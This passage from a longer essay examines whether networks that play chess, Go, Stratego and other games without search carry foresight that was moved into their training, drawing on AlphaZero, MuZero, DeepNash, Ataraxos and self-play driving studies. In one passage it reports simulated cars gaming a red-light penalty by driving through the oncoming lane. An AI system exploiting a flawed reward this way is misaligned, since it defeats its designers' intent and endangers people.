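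Earlier work cited by Badanin found that networks trained on human games can also play above the level of those games if the program always, or nearly always, plays the most probable move. One explanation is that players of similar strength make different mistakes, so the most common move tends to be better than a typical player's move. Where this happens, part of the network's skill comes from averaging many people's decisions, not from any individual player's foresight.

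Language models that learned from text are a looser version of the same case. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general-purpose OpenAI model, by giving it the moves of the game so far. It rated 1,755 on Lichess, mostly against bots, and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. Its training had no chess-specific target, and it presumably learned from game records in its training text. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that a network of the same general type with 50 million weights, trained only on a few million game records, reached a rating of about 1,300 and played legal moves 99.8% of the time, without signs of memorisation. It also describes a language model with 3 billion weights that learned to name Stockfish's best moves and reached 1,788. These ratings come from different tests, so the small difference between 1,755 and 1,788 means little.

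### The strongest search-free play so far

Even in 2024, Ruoss and colleagues did not have the strongest search-free network. They acknowledge that networks from Leela Chess Zero rated higher than theirs without search. Leela's developers made the same point in February 2024 in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network*. In 1,000 tests on Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800, using DeepMind's procedure of evaluating every legal move, their newest networks were significantly more accurate than DeepMind's 270-million-weight transformer.

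Puzzles are an unreliable guide to playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network on puzzles alone, which raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its playing strength by 258 Elo points. C1, a language model that reasons about positions in text, solves chess problems better than many larger models, but Badanin found that it drew only 12 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and won none.

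Monroe and colleagues trained a network called Leela-CF to predict game results and to reproduce the move preferences of Leela's tree search, which had examined 600 positions per move. They then entered it in a tournament with DeepMind's networks, with the large network's rating again fixed at 2299. Leela-CF rated 2374 when it ran once per move and played its most probable move. It rated 2466 when the program instead evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best, which gives an expected score of 72% against DeepMind's large network. These are the highest ratings on this scale among the 2025 and 2026 results gathered here, but newer Leela networks may be stronger.

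The best "search-free" player in that tournament, rated 2466, looks one move ahead, because it has to generate the position after each move from the rules in order to evaluate it. The version rated 2374 is a cleaner example of play without search.

Miłosz and colleagues name two mismatches in training a network to play without search by copying a search. The search's preferences only roughly indicate which move wins most often for a player who will not search on later turns. The training games were also played with search, and a weaker network without search reaches different positions. They tried to correct both by having the network play itself without search and rewarding it for its results. The best variant gained 17 points (±8) over the original 2374, though they warn that choosing the best of many runs inflates such a gain. The training lasted only about 2,000 steps, so it is weak evidence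 of what longer practice without search could achieve. Almost all of this network's strength came from copying a search.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents a newer system, QUEEN, which couples a language model to a network that had already learned chess. QUEEN explains its choices and gives the line of play it expects. Badanin cites a rating of 2697 for it but measured 2354 over 200 games, at about 35 seconds a move. Because QUEEN writes out expected continuations, it does at least some of its looking ahead at the time of the move, so it only partly fits this category and is poor evidence for either side.

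Searching at the time of the move still adds far more strength than any of these improvements. Matilda, a program that has Stockfish search Maia-3's candidate moves, reached a rating of 3009 in Badanin's tests, over 700 points above Maia-3 alone. The strongest engines all search. In April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a standard list of computer ratings, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

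## Networks trained on the results of their own tree search

DeepMind's chess transformers copied a fixed engine and ended up weaker than it. In 2017 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned without human games or an outside teacher, as did its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Each program trained on the results of a tree search that its own network guided, so those results improved as the network did.

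Researchers had already used each half of this method separately. According to *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020), some had trained a network to reproduce the choices of a slow planner, and others had used a learned policy to steer a planner. A loop that does both is called expert iteration, a name from a 2017 paper by Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber.

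### How the loop works

The network takes a position and returns a value v for it, along with a probability P(a) for each legal move a. Training repeats four steps.

1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of a fixed number of simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't contain yet. The program adds that position to the tree, has the network evaluate it, and updates the average value of every move along the line.
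2. It counts how many simulations began with each legal move and plays one of the moves, with a probability that depends on its share of the count.
3. For every position in the finished game, it stores those shares and the final result.
4. It adjusts the network's weights so that the probabilities move towards the stored shares and the values move towards the results. The updated network guides the searches in the next batch of games.

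Within a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score

Q(a) + 1.25 · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where n(a) is the number of simulations that have already tried move a, N is the total for all the moves, and Q(a) is the average value that move a has produced so far, or 0 if no simulation has tried it. The constant is the one that Hamrick and colleagues use, and their formula also has a logarithmic term that hardly matters in short searches. The second part of the score is large for moves that have a high probability but few simulations. The search therefore begins with the moves the network would have played, and shifts to others if they turn out better.

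In the position from the first section, White wins by capturing a rook with the queen. Suppose the network gives this capture a probability of only 0.1, because the move appears to lose the queen, and gives moves A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose it also estimates White's winning chance at 20% in every position that follows A or B, 10% after the queen capture, and 5% after Black recaptures.

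The first 15 simulations all go to A and B. The 16th explores the queen capture and returns 0.1, and the 27th continues to Black's recapture and returns 0.05. The capture now looks bad, with an average value of 0.075, but its score rises as the other moves receive more simulations, and the 49th simulation explores it again. If the network ranks White's mating move first in the position after the recapture, this simulation reaches checkmate and returns 1, a value set by the rules of chess instead of the network. All 51 remaining simulations then follow the same line, so the final counts are 31 for A, 15 for B and 54 for the queen capture.

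The training target π for this position is 0.31, 0.15 and 0.54. More generally, π(a) is n(a)^(1/T) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all moves. The temperature T is 1 here. At T = 0.5 the program would square the counts, and the capture's target would rise to 0.71. AlphaZero's training then reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the result of the game, the sum runs over the legal moves, and the last term penalises large weights θ. If White wins and the network's value for the position was 0.2, the first term is 0.64. The second is 1.58, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.98 if the network's probabilities matched the target exactly.

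Like Stockfish's labels, this target doesn't record the recapture or the mate, but training the network on it still affects later searches. If the network's probabilities matched the target and its evaluations stayed the same, a new search of this position would find the mate on the fifth simulation instead of the 49th. In a harder position, the search could use the saved simulations to follow longer lines.

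The program also adds a little random noise to the probabilities for the first move of each line. Without this noise, a short search might never try a move that the network gives almost no probability, and the network would keep learning that the move is bad.

### Why the search has to run again

The policy term of the loss is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's shares. If the search is fixed, a network that matches it perfectly reproduces its preferences, including its mistakes, and has nothing further to learn from it. Averaging may remove random mistakes, as it seems to for networks trained on human games, but it can't remove systematic ones.

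In expert iteration, the program repeats the search with the improved network. Each round is planning in Alver and Precup's sense, and the next round starts from its result. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, applied this process to Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Starting from random play and using no human games, his program learned to play as well as a perfect solver on a 9×9 board in a little under three hours on one graphics card.

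The search that picks a move in a training game is decision-time planning. The same search was background planning for the network that later plays without search, because it improved a policy that no longer plans. The rejoinder therefore applies to AlphaZero almost as plainly as to tablebases. An exact model generated the consequences of candidate moves, and training stored a summary of them. But only part of the foresight came from the tree. The result z comes from playing each game to its end, so the network's values rest on experience as well as search.

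### Playing with and without the search

Ruoss and colleagues rated AlphaZero in the same tournament as their own networks. It scored an Elo of 1777 when it played the network's preferred move without search, and 2470 when it ran 400 simulations per move. By the Elo formula, the version with search should take about 98% of the points against the version without it.

Leela Chess Zero uses the same method. Volunteers donate the computing that generates its self-play games and trains its networks. In the same tournament, Leela rated 2292 without search and 2858 with it. Search therefore added 566 points, compared with 693 for AlphaZero. Without search, Leela rated 515 points above AlphaZero and about level with DeepMind's largest transformer.

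Leela's network was later and much better than AlphaZero's, but without search it was still 178 points below AlphaZero with a search of 400 simulations, which gives it an expected score of 26%. The training loop had evidently moved a great deal of skill into the network, but not enough to make up for the search. The two networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

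### Removing the search one use at a time

Search in this loop produces the training targets, chooses the moves in the training games, and chooses the moves when the finished program plays. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses in MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero searches without being given the rules of the game. It learns a model that turns the current observation into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and predicts how each action changes that state. The search runs entirely on hidden states.

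MuZero's loss adds up errors at each step k of an imagined future:

Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖².

Training starts from a recorded moment and feeds the model the next actions the program took, up to five. After each action, it compares the model's predicted reward with the recorded reward, its predicted policy with the shares from the search, and its predicted value with a mixture of later rewards and search values. No term in the loss compares the hidden state with a real board or screen. When Hamrick and colleagues added one, the pattern of results did not change.

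They tested five variants on eight tasks. Three were the video games Ms. Pacman, Hero, and Minipacman (a toy version of Ms. Pacman). In three others, the program controlled a simulated body, either a running cheetah, a standing humanoid, or Acrobot, a double pendulum that it must swing up and balance. The last two were the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

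- The one-step variant used the model only one step ahead to produce training targets, and the network chose every move by itself. Its median score was 46.7.
- With a full search for the targets only, the median was 68.5.
- With a full search for choosing the training moves only, it was 66.7.
- With a full search for both, it was 90.3. The network still played alone in the final test.
- Full MuZero, which also searches in the final test, defines 100.

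Search during training therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between the one-step variant and full MuZero. This is the best direct evidence that most of the benefit of search can come from using it during training. But this figure is based on the median, and the results differ greatly between tasks.

| Score (full MuZero = 100) | Search for both | Search for targets | Search for training moves |
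|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |

In Go, the task closest to chess, the network alone kept only 55.5% of full MuZero's score. It won 40% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, while full MuZero won 72%, a difference of about 235 Elo points. In Acrobot it kept less than a third of the score. The 90.3% figure is therefore evidence mostly from video games and simulated-body tasks that foresight moves into training with little loss.

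Using the search to choose training moves helped almost as much at the median as using it to produce targets. This complicates the idea of displaced foresight, because in that variant the network gains experience of the situations a better player reaches but never learns what the deep search concluded. Choosing training moves by search was not enough in Sokoban, where the network did no better than an untrained one until the search also supplied its targets, but in Hero and Minipacman it was enough for the network to beat full MuZero.

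Hamrick and colleagues made the one-step variant as close as possible to a model-free program, but it still uses the model to look one step ahead, so it doesn't measure learning without foresight. They did not test a version with no model.

### How far ahead the training search has to look

Hamrick and colleagues also limited search depth during training to one, two, three or five steps, keeping the number of simulations the same, and then tested the network without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks, but deeper search helped in Ms. Pacman, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go and hurt in Minipacman. Even in Sokoban and Go, training with two-step search produced a reasonably strong network.

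A shallow search can produce long-range skill because its evaluations come from a network that earlier searches have improved. If a network learns to recognise positions two steps from a win, the next round of searches can find positions four steps from a win. Tablebase programs build up very long wins in the same way. The rejoinder therefore doesn't require any single search in training to have looked far ahead.

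However, this also weakens the rejoinder a little. Hamrick and colleagues note that a program whose search is only one step deep could be built with model-free techniques, and they conclude that a model may not be necessary for strong final performance in some domains. They add that many popular test tasks may not demand much reasoning. If training needs less look-ahead, less prediction has been moved into it.

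Running more simulations per move during training had a strong positive effect overall, but too many made the resulting network worse in many tasks. Two were enough for the network to learn Ms. Pacman well.

In further tests on the seven tasks other than Go, full MuZero outscored its network without search by a median of only 7.4 percentage points. Increasing the search during play to 625 simulations lowered the score by 4.7 points from the usual setting, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulate over long sequences of simulated moves. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also gives the search information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

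Replacing the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action and picks the one with the highest value, made the programs much worse. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations try each action once, but the resulting choices were far worse than the network's own. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the network's values are unreliable for actions it would seldom take. A value network trained in this loop may predict results well only for the kind of play that produced its training data. This seems to be less of a problem for chess networks, since Leela-CF played better when the program relied on its values.

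### New mazes

A common argument for planning at the moment of decision is that it lets a system handle unfamiliar situations. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes, then tested it on new mazes of both the same and different types. When MuZero searched with its learned model, using up to 125 simulations per move raised its score very slightly, and longer searches lowered it sharply. Searching with the real simulator brought larger gains, especially for programs trained on few mazes, but their scores levelled off far below those of a program trained directly on the new mazes.

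A program whose policy and values did not carry over to the new mazes still did badly in them, even with an exact simulator. If they do carry over, Hamrick and colleagues write, it is unclear whether the program needs a model at all. This counts against the sceptics, who expect that the ability to predict consequences makes a system adaptable. But the result comes from one toy game. The search also relied on the trained network to choose which sequences of moves to explore and to evaluate where they led, so the result is weak evidence about planners that rely less on a learned policy.

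### The price of moving search into training

Jones measured how much extra training it takes to replace search during play. He trained about 200 AlphaZero networks of different sizes on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated them by having each pair play 1,024 games. Every search during training had 64 nodes (positions in the tree). For the 9×9 board, he then varied the search during play from 1 node to 512.

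He found that a tenfold increase in computation during training allowed about a fifteenfold reduction during play with no loss of strength. This held down to a search tree with a single node, where the program relies only on the network's output for the current position.

At this rate, dropping the 64-node search would take about 34 times as much training. A 64-fold reduction equals about 1.54 reductions by a factor of 15 (log 64 / log 15), each of which requires ten times as much training, and 10^1.54 is about 34. This assumes that the network stays the same size, because a larger one would also need more computation for each move. At the same rate, replacing a search of 400 simulations would take about 163 times as much training, but Jones tested only Hex.

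In absolute terms, the extra training needed to replace search takes far more computation than the search uses per move. A network large enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board needs about 500,000 arithmetic operations per forward pass, so dropping the 64-node search saves about 32 million operations per move. If the original training took 10^15 operations, which is within the range that Jones covered, the extra training would take about 3.3 × 10^16. The program would have to play roughly a billion moves to save that much computation.

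Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He came to believe the key difference is that a search during a game only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions that might arise. He did not test this explanation, but it fits the billion-move figure, since most of the positions that training prepares the network for never come up in a particular game.

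The rate may be quite different in other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. In both games, playing strength grew in proportion to training computation raised to the power 0.55. They estimated from Jones's results that the exponent for Hex was about 1.3. Ten times as much training computation therefore adds about 220 Elo points in their two games and 520 in Hex.

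If search at play helps as much in Connect Four as it does in Hex, replacing it with training would take far more compute than Jones's rate implies. Neumann and Gros did not measure how much it helps in Connect Four. They do not know why their exponents differ from Jones's, but suggest that the cause could be the games or the networks, since Jones varied both the depth and the width of his networks and they varied only the width.

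### What training leaves out

Part of the difficulty is that training covers positions unevenly. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that the positions in AlphaZero's games follow Zipf's law. A position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common position occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one, and many positions hardly ever occur. In Connect Four, the networks judged rarer positions less accurately.

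This is surprising because common positions tend to come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by calculation. The time a conventional solver needs falls steeply as positions get rarer, so the networks were least accurate in positions that a search can settle quickly. If other games are similar, a short search during play is most useful where training has left the largest errors. The pattern also fits the errors that Haque and colleagues found in Leela's handling of rare chess endings.

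In checkers and in Oware, a board game in which players move seeds between pits, Neumann and Gros found that playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In both games, play converges on a fairly small set of final positions, so these come up very often in training. The largest networks judged these positions better than smaller networks did, but judged important early positions worse.

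Recent programs still play better when they search during play. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, used AlphaZero-style programs for Pac-Man, Tetris, Snake, 11×11 Hex and 9×9 Go. More simulations produced better moves but took longer, which matters in their versions of these games because the game continues or the player's clock runs while the program computes.

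In the three video games, the program's network chooses actions without search, in about two milliseconds, while a tree search plans a later action in the background. A small extra network decides how long each search lasts. This arrangement did better than searches of fixed length. A search-free policy can act before the situation changes, an advantage that is hidden in board games where the opponent waits.

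### Planning in advance with a flawed model

AlphaZero and Jones's Hex program search with exact rules, so whatever they store is at least derived from the real game. Alver and Precup studied what happens when the model is wrong or has to be learned, using gridworlds in which an agent moves from cell to cell towards a goal.

Alver and Precup began with simple versions of the planners that stored values in a table. The decision-time planner ran simulated attempts from the current cell and improved on a fixed policy by one step. The background planner kept updating its table until it had found the best policy according to the model. Both planners were given a series of models, from one that put the goal in the wrong place to one that put it in the right place. Background planning did worse than decision-time planning with the misleading models and better with the accurate ones, because it optimised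 fully against the model.

When neural networks replaced the tables, decision-time planning performed as well as background planning or better. Alver and Precup attribute this mainly to how the two update their value networks. Their background planner trains its value network partly on experience generated by the learned model, so the network can learn the model's errors along with its useful predictions. Their decision-time planner updates its values only from real experience. In harder mazes, training on simulated experience slowed the background planner's learning, and training on it alone could prevent the planner from ever playing well.

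The decision-time planner also did significantly better on mazes that differed from its training mazes, because it could plan again when it met them. Hamrick and colleagues measured only small gains in new Minipacman mazes, but they switched search on and off in one trained program, whereas Alver and Precup compared programs that had trained differently. Part of the planner's advantage may therefore come from its cleaner training. Both experiments used small artificial worlds.

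These results make chess and Go the favourable case for displaced foresight, because a program that knows the rules exactly can store the results of its search without also storing a model's mistakes. They also suggest that, even with exact rules, if the task changes after training, a policy that did all its planning beforehand needs more experience before it can improve.

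## Practice in simulators and in learned models

AlphaZero's training compares several continuations before each move, and its network learns from the results. Some other programs reach expert level without any search to pick their moves during training or grade their positions afterwards. They play whole games against themselves and make the winner's moves more likely. These programs are the hardest case for the rejoinder, because nothing in their training obviously works out consequences in advance.

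### Crediting a move after the game

Many of these programs learn by policy gradient. Once a game is over, the program goes back through the positions in which it had to move and adjusts the network's weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ + α (G − v) ∇ log π(a | s).

Here a is the move the network played in position s, and π(a | s) is the probability it gave that move. The return G is the total reward from that point to the end of the game, and v is the network's earlier estimate of G. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of move a fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes the move more likely if the game went better than estimated and less likely if it went worse.

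Suppose a network gives moves A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the network values the position at 0.1. The program happens to play C and wins sixty moves later, so G − v is 0.9. Networks usually compute a raw score for each move, exponentiate the scores, and divide each result by the total to get probabilities. If the three scores are the only weights and α is 0.5, the rule adds 0.36 to the score of C and subtracts 0.225 from A's and 0.135 from B's. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.42, 0.28 and 0.30.

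C may have had nothing to do with the win, since the opponent could have blundered on move fifty. The rule can't tell, and it depends on such accidents cancelling out over many games. Suppose that games in which the program plays A from this position return 0.2 on average, games with B return −0.4 and games with C return 0.6. Weighted by the original probabilities, the average is 0.1, so the network's estimate was right. DeepNash, the program discussed below, uses a version of the rule that divides G − v by the probability of the chosen move, so that learning about rare moves isn't slower. Over many games, and leaving aside a correction that comes later, the probability of each move then changes at the rate

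π(a) [Q(a) − Σ π(b) Q(b)],

where Q(a) is the average return of move a and the sum runs over all the moves. This gives +0.05 for A, −0.15 for B and +0.10 for C. A gains at first, although C is better, because the rule favours anything above the average. Once the average passes 0.2, A starts to lose probability too.

The program never works out what A or B would have led to in the game where it played C. It plays the game to the end, and the update rule then spreads credit for the outcome across the moves it made. The only forecast is v, a single number that predicts the game's outcome, and the basic rule works without it. If v were set to zero, the average change in the weights would be the same, but individual games would be a noisier guide and learning would be slower.

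### DeepNash

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind's DeepNash learned to play Stratego, a board wargame. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a ten-by-ten board and then tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights. Search methods for poker keep track of what the opponent might hold, which is 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Stratego has too many possibilities for that, with more than 10^33 ways to arrange the pieces. Perolat and colleagues trained DeepNash without search and without a model of how the opponent is likely to have placed the pieces.

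Self-play with hidden information tends to cycle. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If one player favours heads, the other learns to exploit that, the first player adapts, and neither settles. DeepNash's training therefore changes the reward. Each move reduces the player's reward by 0.2 × log(π(a) / π′(a)), where π is the player's current policy and π′ is a reference policy that stays fixed for a while. This penalises drifting away from the reference, and play converges. The resulting policy then becomes the next reference, and the process repeats. In Perolat and colleagues' matching pennies example, the reference starts at 99.9% heads for both players, and the first round converges with one player showing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Later rounds approach a Nash equilibrium, in which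 neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

The learner receives only the records of finished games, which list each player's observations, the moves, their probabilities and the rewards. It processes each record from the last move to the first, so it credits each move based on the game's actual outcome, up to 3,600 steps later. The network's input includes the ranks that each enemy piece could still have under the rules, but this information describes the present position.

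In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a website for Stratego players, and placed third in both the site's annual and all-time rankings. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival program, think these results overstate its strength (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). Most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, which is still a good record against people attending a world championship, but most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

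Some of DeepNash's play looks calculated. In one game on Gravon, it chased an enemy 8 with an unidentified piece, as a player holding the 10 would. The opponent brought up the Spy, the only piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it, and lost it because the chasing piece was a low-ranked Scout. In another game, DeepNash was behind by a 7 and an 8, but its network valued the position at 0.403, equivalent to winning about 70% of the time. The opponent had revealed most of its strongest pieces, while DeepNash had revealed none of its own and went on to win. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" because that is how a human observer would naturally describe the play. The training rule made certain moves with certain pieces more likely because games that contained them went well, without ever representing a bluff as such.

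DeepNash looks ahead a little when it plays. It first drops most moves with a probability below 3%. For each remaining move, it uses the rules and the value network to look two steps ahead, assuming the luckiest arrangement of hidden pieces and the worst reply from a restricted set. If a move looks clearly worse than the current position even under these assumptions, the program rejects it. This check affected fewer than 1.5% of turns on Gravon and didn't significantly improve DeepNash's results against a copy without it. So it removed occasional blunders against people but can't account for the general level of play.

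### Stratego with search at the board

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, also learns Stratego by self-play without search. After that training, a second network learns from the recorded games to predict the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces. In real games, Ataraxos uses both networks before each move. It samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, tries each candidate move in them, and lets its move network play both sides for up to 40 half-moves. It then averages the values of the resulting positions, shifts probability towards the moves that did well, and draws its move from the adjusted probabilities. With 1,000 of these simulated continuations, a move takes about 1.3 seconds.

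Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 in a series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Its training took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training took 5.5 billion games and cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. So much of the gap between the two programs is due to better learning as well as to search.

In Sokota and colleagues' tests, adding the search used against Niemeijer raised the move network's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. By the Elo formula, the version with search should score about 67% against the version without. They warn that Elo is a flawed measure in Stratego because good players randomise, which can narrow the margins. Even so, the 123-point gain is much smaller than the 566 points that search added to Leela in chess.

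The best evidence about play without search came about because of a delay. Barrage Stratego is a faster version with eight pieces on each side. The network that guesses hidden pieces was still training when the matches were due to start, so Sokota and colleagues entered the move network by itself. It played 50 games against each of three players:

- against the world number one, Niemeijer, it won 26, lost 21 and drew 3;
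- against the number three, it won 36, lost 12 and drew 2;
- against the number four, it won 29, lost 17 and drew 4.

Luck could explain the close result against Niemeijer, but not the total of 91 wins to 50 losses. Niemeijer then played 50 games against the version with search and lost 31 to 14 with 5 draws, although he had already had a whole series to study how the network played. The network that outplayed three of the four best players in the world used no search in training or during play, so anyone defending the rejoinder has to find the foresight in its self-play.

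In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) got a similar result from training on an online strategy game with hidden information. They used a plain policy gradient and based the reward only on whether the program won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

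### Whether a simulator predicts anything

Defenders could say that all of this practice took place in a simulator. The simulator returned the next position for every move, so it meets the definition of a model. Sutton and Barto's textbook defines planning as any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy, so self-play counts. Most researchers would still call it model-free learning, as Perolat and colleagues do in their title. They mean partly that the learner uses only the records of games, and partly that DeepNash doesn't estimate the probability of each hidden arrangement. Zhao uses "planning" for the reasoning by which an agent decides what to do in the future, which is hard to apply to a program that plays a game and learns who won.

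It is more useful to ask what the program does with the simulator. Search has to return to a position and try a different move. Sokota and colleagues say they built their simulator to restart a board from a chosen mid-game position in order to support search. Self-play didn't need this feature, because each game ran from the opening to the end before a new one began. The same code therefore served as an environment during self-play and as a model when the program searched during a match.

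A self-play game of Stratego is a real game, not a forecast of one. If clerks had played DeepNash's billions of games on wooden boards, making the moves the network selected and recording the results, the same random choices would have produced identical records and an identical trained network. Nobody would say that the clerks had predicted anything, and the code that enforces Stratego's rules does the same job faster. AlphaZero's search is different because it applies the rules to moves that nobody ever plays.

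One good objection to this is that practice also compares alternatives, but slowly. Across many games the program plays A in some and C in others, and the network ends up preferring whichever did better. The consequences of moves do shape the network this way, but the program observed them rather than predicting them. A defender who claims only that the network learned from consequences has given up the claim about prediction, and has to accept that the weaker claim is also true of an animal whose instincts come from natural selection.

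The other objection is that in self-play the training opponent stands in for the real one. DeepNash trained against itself and later faced people. Its designers reduced this problem by aiming for a Nash equilibrium, since an exact equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent and needs no guess about how people play. The problem remains for search. Ataraxos's simulated continuations use its own network for both sides, and a penalty keeps the search from moving far from that network's first choices. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1733, 362 points below that of the network playing without search. They attribute the drop to the search having learned to exploit quirks of its simulated opponent that real opponents didn't share.

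Ataraxos also makes it harder to draw a sharp line between search and practice. Its search is designed to perform one more training update, treating the simulated results as if they had come from self-play and applying the training rule only to the current position. Anyone who counts that update as foresight at the board has to explain why the same update doesn't count during training. The best explanation is probably that at the board the program tries several moves from one position but plays only one, so most of the consequences it considers never happen, whereas in self-play they all do.

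### A simulator that stands for the road

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, in which copies of the policy drove the other cars. The simulator, Gigaflow, generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. Training used no human driving data, yet the policy did better than the previous best system on recorded real-world scenarios with human drivers. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, though neither this result nor the comparison comes from a physical car.

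When a simulator returns a car's next position, that position represents what a car on a road would do, and it can be wrong. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes several such errors from an attempt to reproduce the approach on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where the team hopes to run it on a real vehicle.

- In early experiments the cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage. Sisask and colleagues then limited each car's grip, so that a car entering a bend too fast runs wide.
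- The policies made no real progress in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, because they steered too much or too little. They began to work after Sisask and colleagues multiplied every steering and acceleration command in training by a hidden random factor between 0.9 and 1.1.
- The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. Some cars learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected in CARLA. Most of the others came from a difference in definition, since CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light changes.

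Sisask and colleagues trained two policies with different network designs, which scored between 17 and 30 on three CARLA benchmarks, while Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. Gigaflow trained on CARLA's own maps and used a network about ten times larger. Sisask and colleagues also didn't penalise cars for crossing stop lines, which lowered their policies' scores. One of their policies avoided collisions with cars and pedestrians about as well as Gigaflow.

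The cars learned to yield without any reward for stopping at stop signs, a good example of competence without a rule. Of their 117 stop-sign violations, 62% happened when the junction had no other vehicle, or none that the car had to deal with. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone, but in front of the sign or beyond it. It failed to stop and created danger in only the remaining 14%.

The label of displaced foresight fits the driving simulator much better than it fits Stratego. The designers decided how tyres grip, what a red light is and what a collision costs, and training turned those decisions into a policy. Although training used no search, the policy still fitted itself to the simulator's errors, as Alver and Precup's background planner did when its model was misleading. The foresight belonged to the designers, who foresaw how roads work in general but not that a car would use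 the wrong lane to avoid a red line.

The random steering factors complicate this, because a policy that has to cope with many slightly different cars can't rely on an exact prediction of how its own car will respond. Sisask and colleagues got the policy to work in a new simulator by randomly varying the steering in the old one.

Other drivers are a further source of error. *SPACeR* (2025) reports that policies trained only against copies of themselves may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that, in one of its two tests, the rate of at-fault collisions was 46.2% for a policy trained on 10 maps, 7.6% with 1,000 maps and 4.1% with 10,000. Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to training on 100 maps cut the rate from 29.9% to 18.0%, while adding three hours cut it only to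 24.0%. The variety of simulated worlds evidently matters a great deal, as one would expect if practice gives a policy experience of situations rather than a general ability to predict what happens next.

### Practising in a learned model

A program can also learn its own simulator, as in Sutton's Dyna, the classic design from around 1990. For example, an agent walks once from cell 1 of a three-cell corridor to a goal at the end that gives a reward of 1, where each further step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. A simple model-free learner that updates each cell from the value of the next one as it goes learns only that stepping forward from cell 3 is worth 1, because cells 2 and 3 still had a value of zero when it updated the cells before them. It needs two more walks to learn a value for cell 1.

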